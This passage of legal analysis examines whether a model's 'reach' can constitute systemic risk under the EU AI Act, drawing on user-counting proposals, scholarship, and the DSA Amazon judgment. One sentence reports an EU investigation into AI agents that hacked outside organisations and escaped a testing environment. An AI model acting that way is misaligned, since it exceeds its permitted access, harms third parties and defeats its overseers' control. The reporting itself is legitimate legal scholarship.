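The definition works well for counting the people who interact with a model, but poorly for measuring its market impact, including how much the economy depends on it. If a bank used a model to assess a million loan applications but only 20 employees interacted with it, the study would count 20 people. The authors deliberately exclude the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, which they describe as a different conception of reach. They also exclude the effects of AI in general on jobs, because the Act regulates particular models.

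### Counting users

The proposed metrics depend on how people get access to the model:

- For an app or website with accounts, count the registered users who send more than N requests in a period T, such as a month.
- For one without accounts, count the internet (IP) addresses that do so. This is less exact, because one person may use several addresses.
- For an API, the connection through which other software uses a model, count the customers who make more than N requests.

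N should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Röttger and colleagues prefer counting customers to counting API keys, the access codes that software uses, because one customer may have many keys and a key is not tied to a particular model. But one API customer may be a company whose product has millions of users, so Röttger and colleagues want that company to report its own users.

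In an invented example, a developer's chatbot has 3 million registered users and receives requests from another 200,000 addresses without accounts. The developer also has 20,000 API customers, one of which runs an app with 1.5 million users. The developer reports 3.22 million users and the app company reports 1.5 million, which the authority adds to get 4.72 million. This total counts the app company as well as its users, and may count some people twice because they use both the chatbot and the app. The authors expect such double counting to make a negligible difference.

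Each company above a reporting threshold would send these figures every month in a standard file, and the authority would add them up for each model. According to the paper, a sensible reporting threshold would probably be in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of companies. A model's reach might become relevant to systemic risk only at millions of users. The paper recommends collecting data for several months before setting either threshold, because very little is public about how many people in the EU use each model.

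These figures measure a model's audience, so they are hard to compare with the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, which reflect its place in the economy. If "business users" means developers, as the Spanish Presidency explained in October 2023, a model with 10,000 of them is presumed to have market impact even if hardly anyone uses their products. By the study's count, that model has about 10,000 users, far below the millions at which reach might start to matter.

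The study considers but rejects public data that is easier to collect, such as GitHub stars, news stories, Google searches and downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Download counts do not show how many people used a model last month, or how many of them were in the EU. Such figures also cannot show when a model falls back below a threshold. Closed models have no download counts, and a company could manipulate some of the other measures.

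Surveys fail because the Act regulates models, while most people know only that they use ChatGPT, not which version of which model answers them. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, so a survey would not have to separate every dated version. It would still have to separate models from different training runs behind the same chatbot, and few users could tell these apart. The authority would also need to survey a large, representative sample in the member states repeatedly, perhaps monthly.

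The remaining source is the companies' own records, but the study does not address whether the Act lets anyone demand them. The study uses "provider" for any organisation that gives people access to a model, including cloud services that host other developers' models, while the Act defines the provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Commission may be able to ask that company for user numbers, but much of the proposed count would have to come from other organisations.

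### Where the legal argument falls short

Röttger and colleagues base their legal case on Recital 110, Recital 111, points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII, and Article 3(65). They quote each one and infer that the Act "foresees the possibility" of taking reach into account. They call this legally feasible in the summary, but write in the conclusions only that it may have a legal basis.

The four passages are enough to show that reach is relevant to whether the Commission designates a model, since Annex XIII tells it to consider reach when deciding. Article 3(65) is an obstacle to the study's more ambitious claim that popular models of ordinary ability pose systemic risks, because it requires a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. A bias that any reasonably capable model can have is not specific to those capabilities in any ordinary sense. The study quotes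 these words in support of its claim but does not try to reconcile them with its examples. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) treat the same words as a real limit and ask why discrimination should count only when it comes from the most advanced models.

The study also differs from Article 3(65) in the effect it attributes to reach, which is harm to society rather than an impact on the market. It does not explain how a political or cultural slant would affect the Union market. Its argument would need that explanation under Reading A but not under Reading B. Under Reading B, however, the harm would satisfy this part of the definition by itself, and reach would matter only as evidence that the harm is large. Recital 110 supports the study's argument better than the definition does.

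Article 51(1)(b) arguably allows the Commission to designate a model for an equivalent impact, whatever the definition requires. That might bring a popular but ordinary model into the class. It would not ensure that anyone dealt with the bias, because the provider's extra duties concern only *systemic* risks as Article 3(65) defines them.

The study concludes from the third draft that most of the duties are general enough to help, since a company could report on bias as easily as on dangerous capabilities. But under the final Code, the provider would list discrimination as a possible risk and could then drop it because it lacks the first essential characteristic. The provider would still have to assess the four specified risks, including manipulation, but those are mostly dangers of very capable models.

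The difficulty largely disappears if the argument covers only models that are both advanced and popular. Such models have high-impact capabilities, and the research on dialect prejudice suggests that at least some biases grow with those capabilities. The Commission's most recent wording also points to this combination. In October answers on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission (2025) wrote that some "powerful AI models that are widely used" could pose systemic risks.

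## Scholarship and the Amazon judgment on reach and systemic risk, 2025 to 2026

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, uses reach much more simply than the AI Act does. A platform with enough users must manage systemic risks, even if nobody has proved that it poses any. Scholars have compared the two laws to work out what the AI Act's definition requires. In November 2025, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, explained what makes a risk "systemic" under the DSA in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), which gave scholars new material for the comparison.

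### A summary of the definition without reach

Hacker and colleagues note that Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act seems to classify every model with high-impact capabilities as a model with systemic risk, while Article 3(65) adds further conditions. They conclude that these capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient", because a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Their example is a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails. The Commission's guidelines rule out arguments based on mitigations such as guardrails, but the general point still holds, because Article 52 allows other arguments that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk.

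They then reduce the definition to three elements. The risk must be significant for an interest such as fundamental rights or public health, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to propagate at scale:

S and N and P

This summary omits both market impact and reach. A few pages later, Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for requiring market impact. They accept that "a separate market impact needs to be shown" even when a model harms fundamental rights, which gives the same test as the Code of Practice (S and M and N and P). Like the Code, the paper is therefore close to Reading A in cases of harm. They leave open whether reach could replace the harm, because they never discuss the "or". When they quote the clause on market impact, they replace "their reach" with an ellipsis. Their full quotation of the definition also lacks the comma after "reach" on which Reading B depends.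 These slips are small, but they suggest that the paper is weak authority on how the clause divides.

The omission is surprising because wide adoption matters to their own theory. They think AI can create systemic risk at four levels, and one of these is a single model on which hundreds of applications depend, so that one fault disrupts them all at once. The outage that stops thousands of firms from trading is a risk of this kind.

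They compare the AI Act with the DSA and find an element of reach in both, but they locate the AI Act's version in the closing words about propagation. They say the DSA concerns "horizontal" spread among users, while the AI Act concerns "vertical" spread into products built on a model. This reading makes "due to their reach" almost a repetition of the propagation condition, and it fits poorly with Annex XIII, which counts registered end-users as well as business users. A model's audience and its place in a chain of products are different facts, so it is better to keep R and P separate.

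### Whether fundamental rights are part of the Union market

Hacker and colleagues dislike the market condition they find in the text. They argue that large-scale discrimination violates human dignity, but its effect on the market may be indirect or diffuse. They therefore propose a broader meaning of "Union market", reasoning that law creates and shapes the market and that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it, so damage to those rights can count as an impact on the market. They add that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights and applies to many activities that are not commercial transactions.

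If this argument extended to all the listed harms, every significant harm would also be a market impact. N would imply M, and Reading A would turn into Reading B:

S and M and (R or N) and P

would become

S and ((M and R) or N) and P

A supporter of Reading B could therefore get the desired result without relying on the English comma. But the argument covers only fundamental rights, so harm to health or safety would need a similar argument of its own.

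The argument also conflicts with Hacker and colleagues' own view that a separate market impact must be shown. If damage to rights is automatically an impact on the market, that requirement disappears. They could answer that "significant" still requires harm on a large scale, which would keep some role for the condition. A harder problem is that breaking one of the market's rules is different from having an impact on the market. A shop that turns away a customer because of his ethnicity breaks such a rule but has little impact on the market.

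Other provisions favour the narrower meaning. Annex XIII uses the number of business users to presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market. That number is a sensible measure of economic importance but a poor measure of damage to rights. The first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act in July, describes the Act as improving the functioning of the internal market "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. The recital treats improving the market and ensuring this protection as related but separate aims.

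The DSA gives the broader meaning some support. Its first article, which the General Court summarised in *Amazon*, aims at a properly functioning internal market through rules for an online environment that protects fundamental rights. This supports a more modest version of the argument, in which widespread discrimination is evidence of a market impact. If many people could not get loans or jobs on fair terms because lenders and employers used the same biased model, the credit and labour markets would clearly suffer. The argument is much harder to make for a free chatbot that demeans a minority without changing what anyone buys, sells or earns.

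### What "specific to" leaves of the argument from reach

The paper is more useful on the capability condition, for which Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings:

- The *category* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude most risks, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models, where level means the probability of harm combined with its severity.
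- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models share them. Writing text would count, and so discrimination and false information could qualify.

They would prefer the third meaning as policy but conclude that the second is correct. Article 51 connects high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted as a high-impact capability. The Commission's guidelines also assume that these capabilities are particular to the most advanced models. Recital 110 fits a test of degree, because it describes risks as increasing with capabilities.

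This test excludes any risk that is roughly the same in advanced and less advanced models, so a popular but ordinary model poses no systemic risk, however large the harm. This is a more precise objection to the Joint Research Centre's study of reach than the complaint that bias is not a frontier problem. To meet the test, the study would have to show that a bias becomes significantly more likely or more serious as models improve.

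The test is also difficult to meet in the clearest example of reach without a listed harm. Suppose that 5,000 firms run their billing on a frontier model and another 5,000 run theirs on a two-year-old model. An outage of either could do the same damage, because the danger comes from the firms' dependence on the model and not from what it can do. To satisfy S, the Commission would have to connect the danger to the frontier model's capabilities. It might show that firms had given the model work that no lesser model could take over during an outage, which would make the outage longer or more costly. Without such evidence, a frontier model could have an enormous market impact through its reach and still not meet the definition.

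Hacker and colleagues also identify a "moving target problem". As better models appear, an older one stops being among the most advanced, although its risks and uses may not have changed. This matters for reach because firms need time to build products on a model, so its business use may peak after more advanced models have appeared. They recommend that the legislature remove the link to the most advanced models from the definition of systemic risk and limit the extra duties through express thresholds. Their examples include training computation, benchmark results and company size, but not the number of users.

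### Palumbo's comparison of the two laws

In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, the legal scholar Palumbo (2026) summarises a systemic risk as one with a major effect on the Union market, which may come either from reach or from harm to the listed interests. This matches Reading A, in which both are causes of the market impact. But he does not analyse the "or" when he compares the two laws, so his wording only weakly supports that reading.

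Palumbo does conclude, from the AI Act's references to high-impact capabilities and training computation, that a provider can create systemic risks even with a small customer base. This contradicts Reading C, which always requires reach. But his evidence comes mainly from the classification rules, which are clearer about which models enter the class than about what a systemic risk is.

Elsewhere he suggests that systemic risks under both laws are large-scale societal impacts that "entail negative effects" on protected interests. Taken literally, this would exclude market impact that comes from reach but causes no harm, although his paraphrase of the definition seemed to include it. He also thinks the phrase "society as a whole" may be broad enough to make the list of harms open-ended.

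Palumbo disagrees with Hacker and colleagues about the market condition. The DSA refers to systemic risks "in the Union", and the AI Act to an impact "on the Union market". Palumbo suggests that this may make no practical difference, since both laws rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the internal market. Hacker and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the shared legal basis. The DSA's drafters relied on the same article without restricting systemic risk to market effects, so the AI Act's drafters did not have to include that restriction. This seems the better argument, because a shared legal basis does not make two differently worded conditions mean the same thing.

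### Amazon's argument that a systemic risk needs a system

The Commission designated Amazon Store as a very large online platform in April 2023. The DSA requires this designation for platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about 10% of its population. Amazon had published a figure above the threshold. It did not dispute that figure but argued that the rule was unlawful because it imposed heavy duties on marketplaces to prevent systemic risks that they do not cause. It relied on the freedom to conduct a business, among other rights.

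Part of Amazon's argument concerned the word "systemic". The company said that banks pose systemic risks because their businesses are interconnected and together form a global financial system. By contrast, it said, marketplaces do not depend on one another, so they form no system and there is no risk of contagion between them. The General Court summarised this argument in paragraph 69 of the judgment and rejected it in paragraph 70. It held that the DSA aims to mitigate risks to society as a whole that could affect "a significant part of the population", not risks that marketplaces pose as parts of a system. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, also concludes from these paragraphs that marketplaces can create systemic risks even though they are independent of each other.

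The judges took this aim from the DSA's recitals. According to Recital 75, the largest platforms need special duties because of their importance "due to their reach", especially as measured by the number of users. According to Recital 76, systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact once a platform's users amount to a significant share of the population, and the threshold is set at 45 million. Palumbo's commentary on the judgment, *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, concludes that scale and impact make a risk systemic, and that interconnection matters only if it adds to them.

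The General Court, however, considered whether marketplaces could cause the risks listed in Article 34 of the DSA, rather than treating a large audience as a risk in itself. Those risks include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, public security and public health. The court noted that people could use advertisements and customer comments to spread illegal content, and that sellers could offer dangerous products, which more people could obtain if the audience was larger. This was enough to uphold the rule, because the judges would intervene only if the legislature had made a manifest error.

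Amazon also argued that the legislature should have used qualitative criteria. The Commission had considered criteria based on a platform's social and economic effects, but expected case-by-case decisions to take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. The judges accepted that such criteria would have delayed the new duties. The fashion retailer Zalando had lost a similar case in September 2025, in which the judges agreed that the Commission could treat more than 83 million people as exposed to Zalando's platform, according to eucrim's *GC*. Palumbo notes that the court in *Zalando* also held that the Commission need not assess whether a particular service actually creates systemic risks.

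Both sides have appealed in *Amazon*. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported the company's appeal in February. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission won the case but also appealed, arguing that the judges should not have allowed Amazon to challenge certain DSA provisions in this way. If the Court of Justice agrees with the Commission, it may not need to decide what "systemic" means, and paragraph 70 would lose much of its authority.

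### How the ruling helps an argument from reach

The phrases "due to their reach", from Recital 75 of the DSA, and "actual or foreseeable negative effects", from Article 34, reappear almost unchanged in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The AI Act's drafters probably borrowed them, just as they seem to have taken the words about market impact from the Digital Markets Act. In the DSA, reach explains which companies have extra duties, while the negative effects are among the risks those companies must assess. The AI Act put the two phrases in a single definition with "or" between them, which may be why it is hard to see what kind of risk reach alone is supposed to describe.

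A lawyer who relies on reach can make good use of *Amazon* because of the shared vocabulary. A provider would struggle to argue that its model poses no systemic risk merely because it is independent of other companies' models. A good record would not necessarily help either, since the General Court held that even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, its platform could still expose many people to illegal content in future, as long as it kept its large audience.

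The most useful passage here is paragraph 156, which receives less attention than paragraph 70. In it, the General Court quoted the Commission's finding, from an impact assessment, that the largest platforms have a "significantly higher impact on society and the Single Market" because they reach a large audience. The AI Act requires this same causal link between reach and market impact, and the link does not depend on a particular harm. The finding is about platforms, so it proves nothing about any AI model, but the judges relied on it when they upheld treating marketplaces differently from ordinary online retailers.

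The ruling gives much less support to the view that reach can be a systemic risk without a listed harm, because the judges always returned to the risks listed in Article 34. Article 34 says risk assessments "shall include" those risks, which suggests there may be others. Palumbo treated the list as open-ended in the article he completed before the judgment, but in his later commentary he thinks the judges' repeated references to the listed risks may mean that the list is exhaustive. If the list is exhaustive, reach under the DSA makes a listed risk larger but never replaces it, which is also the role Recital 110 gives reach in the AI Act.

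### Why the ruling may not transfer to the AI Act

The two laws use reach at different points and for different purposes.

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of systemic risk | no general definition, but a list of risks | definition in Article 3(65) |
| Measure of reach | 45 million monthly users | 10,000 registered business users, and a count of end-users with no threshold |
| Effect of passing the threshold | the Commission must designate the platform | the Commission must presume a high market impact and weigh it with the other criteria |
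| Capability condition | none | the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Market impact | no separate condition | always necessary under Readings A and C |

The General Court inferred the meaning of "systemic" from the DSA's recitals because the DSA does not define the term. A court interpreting the AI Act would begin with Article 3(65), which contains conditions that the DSA lacks. An effect on a significant part of the population might help to prove some of those conditions, but it could not replace the link with high-impact capabilities.

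The judges in *Amazon* were also reviewing the legislature's decision that a number should be enough, and the legislature has broad discretion. A challenge to a designation under the AI Act would concern a decision by the Commission, which has to stay within the conditions the legislature set. The argument that individual assessments are slow and expensive would not help the Commission either, because the AI Act's negotiators chose such assessments over automatic classification by reach.

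Part of Amazon's argument may be stronger under the AI Act. The closing words of Article 3(65) require something that can propagate at scale across the value chain, which is closer to contagion between banks than anything in the DSA's test. A provider could argue that many separate users do not make a chain. Paragraph 70 does not address that argument, although Article 3(68) makes it difficult.

### The 2026 amendments and the designation of ChatGPT

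The European Parliament and Council could have used the Digital Omnibus on AI to bring the two laws closer together, but they left the definition, Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. The only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. According to Recital 41 of the new law, these codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity, whereas Hacker and colleagues had written that companies following the Code of Practice benefit from one. The recital is another reason not to give the Code's version of the definition too much weight.

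The Commission can still change how reach counts without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's powers under Articles 51(3) and 52(4) to adopt delegated acts, which amend or supplement details of a law. These powers cover the classification thresholds and the criteria in Annex XIII, including the figure of 10,000 business users. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The powers do not cover Article 3(65), so only the legislature can change the "or".

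In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA because of its reach. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that it joined the list of very large online search engines, a category based on monthly visits by 10% of the EU population. The decision applies to the service and does not classify the models behind it under the AI Act. It required no finding about the models' capabilities.

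The designation may nevertheless reduce the need to rely on reach under the AI Act. The Act's Recital 118 presumes that a provider has met the corresponding duties for a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. The DSA already covers many of the harms people worry about with popular chatbots, such as discrimination and effects on elections. It is less useful for a model that reaches 10,000 businesses through other companies' software and has no large public service of its own. The Commission would then have no platform to designate, and an outage that stopped those businesses from trading would be hard to fit into the list in Article 34 of the DSA.

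## How the Court would probably decide whether reach is enough

### Three routes to court

Amazon obtained its ruling by challenging a designation. The provider of an AI model could do the same, or challenge a Commission decision that rejects its argument that the model presents no systemic risk. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it would have two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision, and appeals on points of law go to the Court of Justice. The judges decide for themselves what a law means, including the word "or", but on complex technical questions, such as whether a model matches the frontier on benchmarks, they usually intervene only if the Commission has made a manifest error.

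A fine could also bring the clause before the judges. Suppose the Commission fines a provider for leaving the risk of a long outage out of its risk assessment. The provider could argue that no listed harm was foreseeable, so the risk was not systemic and it had no duty to assess it. Under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply before imposing a fine. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. But a provider that missed the deadline for challenging its designation probably could not challenge the designation in the fine case.

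The EU is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Litigation over those incidents would probably concern whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and might never address reach.

A national court is a less obvious route, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in Recital 31 of the Digital Omnibus. But the definition could matter in a private lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing systemic risks in frontier AI development, says the Act's definitions of high and systemic risk are important for how EU courts will approach liability. If firms that lost business in an outage sued the provider for failing to assess a systemic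 risk, the national judge would have to decide whether the outage was one. The judge could refer that question directly to the Court of Justice, which would probably be the quickest way to an authoritative answer. A court of last instance would have to refer it unless the answer left no reasonable doubt, and few judges could conclude that the clause is that clear.

The method of interpretation is the same on every route. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies it to another part of the rules on these models. It also considers the principle of proportionality, which a provider could rely on in a dispute about reach.

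### Wording and language versions

The wording best supports Reading A, because the two "due to" phrases most naturally describe two causes of one market impact. It gives the least support to Reading C, which requires both causes even though the text says "or".

A supporter of Reading C could start instead from the word "risk", which Article 3(2) defines through harm. The only harms in the definition of systemic risk are the listed ones, so perhaps the danger always comes from them, and reach only explains how it affects the market. This would explain why a provision about risk mentions something as harmless as popularity. But Article 3 applies its definitions "for the purposes of this Regulation", so the general definition of risk already supplies a harm, and it need not come from the list.

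Reading A also fits all seven language versions examined earlier, while Reading B depends mostly on the English comma after "reach". The Portuguese text would be a stronger basis for Reading B, because under it slow damage to rights by a popular model can count without any market effect of its own.

These versions all have "or", so they don't support Reading C. The case for it would be strongest if many of the other 17 versions have "and", but even that would only lead the Court to consider the general scheme.

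### What the general scheme adds

Recital 111 and the presumption of market impact in Annex XIII(f) support reading reach as an alternative, since neither mentions harm. The capability requirement (S) and the general definition of risk weigh against that reading.

Most of this conflict disappears if each provision is applied only to its own subject. Annex XIII(f) concerns how the Commission can establish market impact, and it does not make market impact sufficient for a systemic risk. The capability requirement and the definition of risk concern what else the Commission must establish. They are compatible with reach replacing a listed harm as the cause of the market impact, as long as the model's capabilities still create some danger.

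Recital 111 is harder to reconcile with the article, because it offers market impact as an alternative to capabilities. A recital cannot override an article, and the article clearly requires a link with high-impact capabilities. The article is less clear about whether a listed harm is always necessary, so the recital can help interpret it on that point. The Court could reasonably give Recital 111 some weight on harm and very little on capabilities.

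Article 55 supports reading the definition as requiring danger. A provider must mitigate its systemic risks, and if harmless popularity were one of them, it could do so only by having fewer customers. The duty makes sense if popularity brings a danger that the provider can reduce, for instance by keeping a backup service ready for an outage. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes the extra duties as addressing "risks of large-scale harm", though a press release is weak evidence of what a definition means.

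The Act's scheme fits poorly with Reading C. Five of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern the model itself, and one of them mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. These criteria would be of little use if a model with few users could never present a systemic risk. Reading C's defenders can point to the two criteria about use and to Recital 110, which says that risks increase with reach, but the fact that the Commission has to weigh reach doesn't make it a condition that every case must meet.

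A provider would do better to give up half of Reading C and argue only that a listed harm is always necessary. The Code of Practice uses this test, which covers dangerous models with few users. But under this reading, deleting the words "due to their reach" would not change the result. The provider could reasonably reply that "society as a whole" is so broad that reach adds little under Reading A either. The Court would probably still prefer a reading that gives the words some role, however small.

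### Purpose and the choice between Readings A and B

Purpose is the step most likely to help Reading B. According to van der Jeught, the weight of each method varies from case to case. But Ćapeta regards purpose as dominant, and Šarčević notes that it can prevail even over the clear meaning of a rule. The Act's aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (Recital 1). A serious threat to health deserves attention whether or not it disturbs trade, and Reading B gives that result directly.

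Reading A's defenders can answer that the same recital begins with the functioning of the internal market, and that a threat serious enough to be systemic will almost always affect it. They could also accept widespread discrimination in lending or hiring as evidence of a market impact. The Court might well prefer this broad view of market impact to Reading B, because it protects much the same interests without requiring a strained reading of the grammar.

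In a case about reach, the judges could hold that reach can replace a listed harm. They could do so without choosing between Readings A and B, because the two differ only over a listed harm with no market impact.

A provider has one good argument from the Act's purpose for requiring a listed harm. Parliament and Council also wanted to promote the uptake of AI, and Recital 4 mentions benefits in healthcare, farming and education that depend on many people using it. Extra duties that apply because a model is popular could discourage the adoption the Act is meant to promote, and the provider could call them disproportionate. This is a strong objection to treating market success as a risk, but it is much weaker where thousands of firms could suffer serious losses, because the extra duties then respond to a danger.

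### What the change from "and with" proves

The drafting history is the strongest argument for Reading C, because the December 2023 compromise had "and with". The later change could mean that the legislature considered the wording for Reading C and rejected it. It could also mean that the requirement of a listed harm survived the revision, because lawyer-linguists revise language and not policy.

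The record does not prove a rejection, because nobody published a reason for the change, and any members of Parliament or ministers who did not notice it cannot have rejected anything. The argument for continuity also has some support in *Posteshop*, where the Court treated the rules on misleading advertising as largely unchanged despite several rounds of redrafting.

But the Court in *Posteshop* was comparing enacted laws, and it used their history to confirm an answer it had already found in the text. A supporter of Reading C would use a draft that never became law to contradict the text. The Court does not let a recital override an article, even though the legislature adopts both, so it is unlikely to let a superseded draft do so.

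The enacted sentence by itself requires a danger, as the December draft did, because it still defines "a risk". The December draft also required the danger to concern one of the five listed interests. The enacted text no longer requires this where reach causes the market impact. Perhaps nobody intended that difference, but it follows from the words Parliament and Council adopted.

The history also supports Reading B slightly, since the December text kept the listed harms separate from the market impact. This could matter in a case about rights, but it would not change the answer on reach. The Court would probably not adopt Reading C. It would most likely hold that reach can replace a listed harm as the cause of market impact, but that the Commission must still prove the rest of the definition.

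### Three invented models

Three examples show what this means in practice. In each of them, assume that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain.

- The *popular model* is at the frontier and has 50 million users in the EU, including 12,000 registered business users. Nobody has shown a listed harm.
- The *restricted model* is also at the frontier, but only 300 testers in the EU can use it. There is credible evidence that it could help someone make a virus more contagious.
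- The *older model* has 60 million users in the EU, but its capabilities are well below the frontier. Its answers are biased against a minority, to about the same degree as those of other models.

| Model and risk | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular model: a long outage stops firms from trading | yes | yes | no, unless this counts as harm to society as a whole |
| Restricted model: a more contagious virus | yes | yes | no |
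| Older model: bias common to all models | no | no | no |

The popular model is already in the class under Article 51(1)(a) because of its capabilities. The choice of reading affects which risks its provider must assess and whether the provider could successfully argue that the model does not belong in the class. Its 50 million users do not trigger any presumption, but its 12,000 business users would trigger the one in Annex XIII(f), which is at least good evidence of a market impact.

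The outage must still be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Suppose the firms let the model handle their customs paperwork from start to finish, and no weaker model can do this work. A week without the model would leave goods stuck at the border, and the losses would be serious economic harm. Under Readings A and B this is a systemic risk, even if nobody's health or rights suffer. If the firms only used the model for proofreading, an older model could replace it the same day. The outage would then fail the capability requirement under every reading, however many users the model had.

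Under Reading C, this provider might exclude the outage from its risk assessment and still have other systemic risks to deal with. A listed harm can be reasonably foreseeable even if nobody has shown one, and a frontier model that can handle customs paperwork on its own may also be able to help with cyberattacks.

The first question is whether the Act's rules on models apply to the restricted model at all. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If the 300 testers are helping the company finish its product, the company may have no duties yet. If they are early customers under a commercial contract, the company has probably placed the model on the market, even if it charges them nothing.

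If it has, the danger to public health is enough under Reading B, without any market impact. Under Reading A the danger must cause a market impact, and an outbreak would certainly do that by closing workplaces and interrupting trade. The provider could object that a model with 300 testers has no impact on the market today, and the versions that attribute the impact to the model seem to support this objection. But the text allows the impact to be due to "reasonably foreseeable" harm. Harm that has not happened yet can only affect the market in the future, so a foreseeable impact has to be enough on this branch of the definition.

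Under Reading C this danger is not a systemic risk, because the model has no significant reach. A supporter of Reading C could reply that the Italian text attributes reach to the risk, and that a contagious virus reaches a great many people. The Court would probably not follow one language version that differs from the others. It is hard to believe the legislature wanted providers to examine the popular model's outages and ignore the restricted model's virus, and Reading C doesn't reliably cover either.

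The older model fails for a different reason. Its bias is a listed harm and its reach is enormous, but the bias is no more likely or serious in the most advanced models. The bias is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities under the test that Hacker and colleagues consider correct. The reading of "or" doesn't change this, because the capability requirement applies to both alternatives that the word joins.

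### Whether "an impact equivalent" is a separate way in

The Commission might still try to designate the older model under Article 51(1)(b), which covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a). If this provision applies independently of the definition of systemic risk, a model could be classified as having systemic risk even though none of its risks meets that definition.

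The Commission could argue that the word "impact" would be pointless if every designated model needed frontier capabilities. Article 51 leaves unclear what the impact must be equivalent to, but the Commission could use Recital 111 to explain it. As the European Commission reproduces it, the recital refers to capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold", so the Commission could compare the older model's effect on the market with that of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 52(5) also helps its case, because the Commission reassesses a designation by applying the Annex XIII criteria to decide whether the model still poses systemic risks. This suggests that designation depends on meeting those criteria.

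In its answers about AI agents, the European Commission adds that factors like autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This may mean that a single criterion can decide a case, but it gives little support to a designation based on reach, because autonomy and tool use belong to a different criterion, the one on evaluating capabilities.

The main obstacle is Article 52(4). In the text that the European Commission publishes, it lets the Commission designate a model "as presenting systemic risks". Systemic risk is a defined term, and a model cannot present one if all its risks fall outside the definition. Designating such a model would also have strange consequences. The provider would have to secure the model and report serious incidents, but its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks would have nothing to apply to, so the bias that worried the Commission could continue.

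The Court could avoid both difficulties by reading the capability requirement as describing a *kind* of risk, one that frontier capabilities make significantly worse but that a lesser model can also pose. Suppose that one in every 1,000 users of a frontier model falls victim each year to a fraud that the model made possible. The older model is less convincing, so the figure is one in 10,000. If the frontier model has 6 million users and the older model has 60 million, each contributes to 6,000 frauds a year:

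6,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 60,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 6,000

The older model's reach makes up for its weaker capabilities, so its impact is equivalent in a fairly literal sense. The risk of fraud per user also grows much greater as models improve, so on this broader view it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could designate the older model because of the frauds if they also had a significant impact on the market, but not because of a bias that is the same in every model.

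This seems the best way to reconcile the provisions, because it gives the word "impact" some effect and respects the defined term. But the words "specific to" count against it, because they suggest a closer link with the capabilities of the model in question. It also conflicts with the Commission's reasoning in the July 2025 guidelines that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the guidelines as allowing a provider to contest a designation by showing that its model lacks those capabilities. If that defence always worked, no model could be designated for impact alone. The guidelines do not bind the Court, but a court that took "specific to" strictly could annul even the designation based on fraud. The outcome is much less certain than the meaning of "or".

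If people use the older model mainly through a popular chatbot, the Digital Services Act may offer a simpler way to deal with its bias. ChatGPT, for instance, has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties of its designation under that law, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Those duties include assessing negative effects on fundamental rights.

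### The provider's right to deny systemic risk

Under Article 52(2), a provider that denies its model presents systemic risk must support that argument with enough evidence, so it cannot simply wait for the Commission to find a harm.

If a listed harm were always necessary, the popular model's provider would have to show that none was reasonably foreseeable. Under Readings A and B, it would also have to show that the model's reach brings no other serious danger with a market impact, such as the customs outage. It could do this by proving that its customers can switch to another model within hours. A large and satisfied user base would not help, because satisfied customers may depend on the model most.

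The article also requires the absence of systemic risk to be "due to its specific characteristics", meaning those of the model. This makes it harder for the restricted model's provider to rely on having only 300 testers, because that number depends on the company's release policy and the company could change it overnight. The provider could reply that Annex XIII includes the number of users among the criteria for designating a model, so user numbers have some bearing on what a model is. Even so, Reading C is the only reading under which a small audience would keep the virus risk from counting as systemic.

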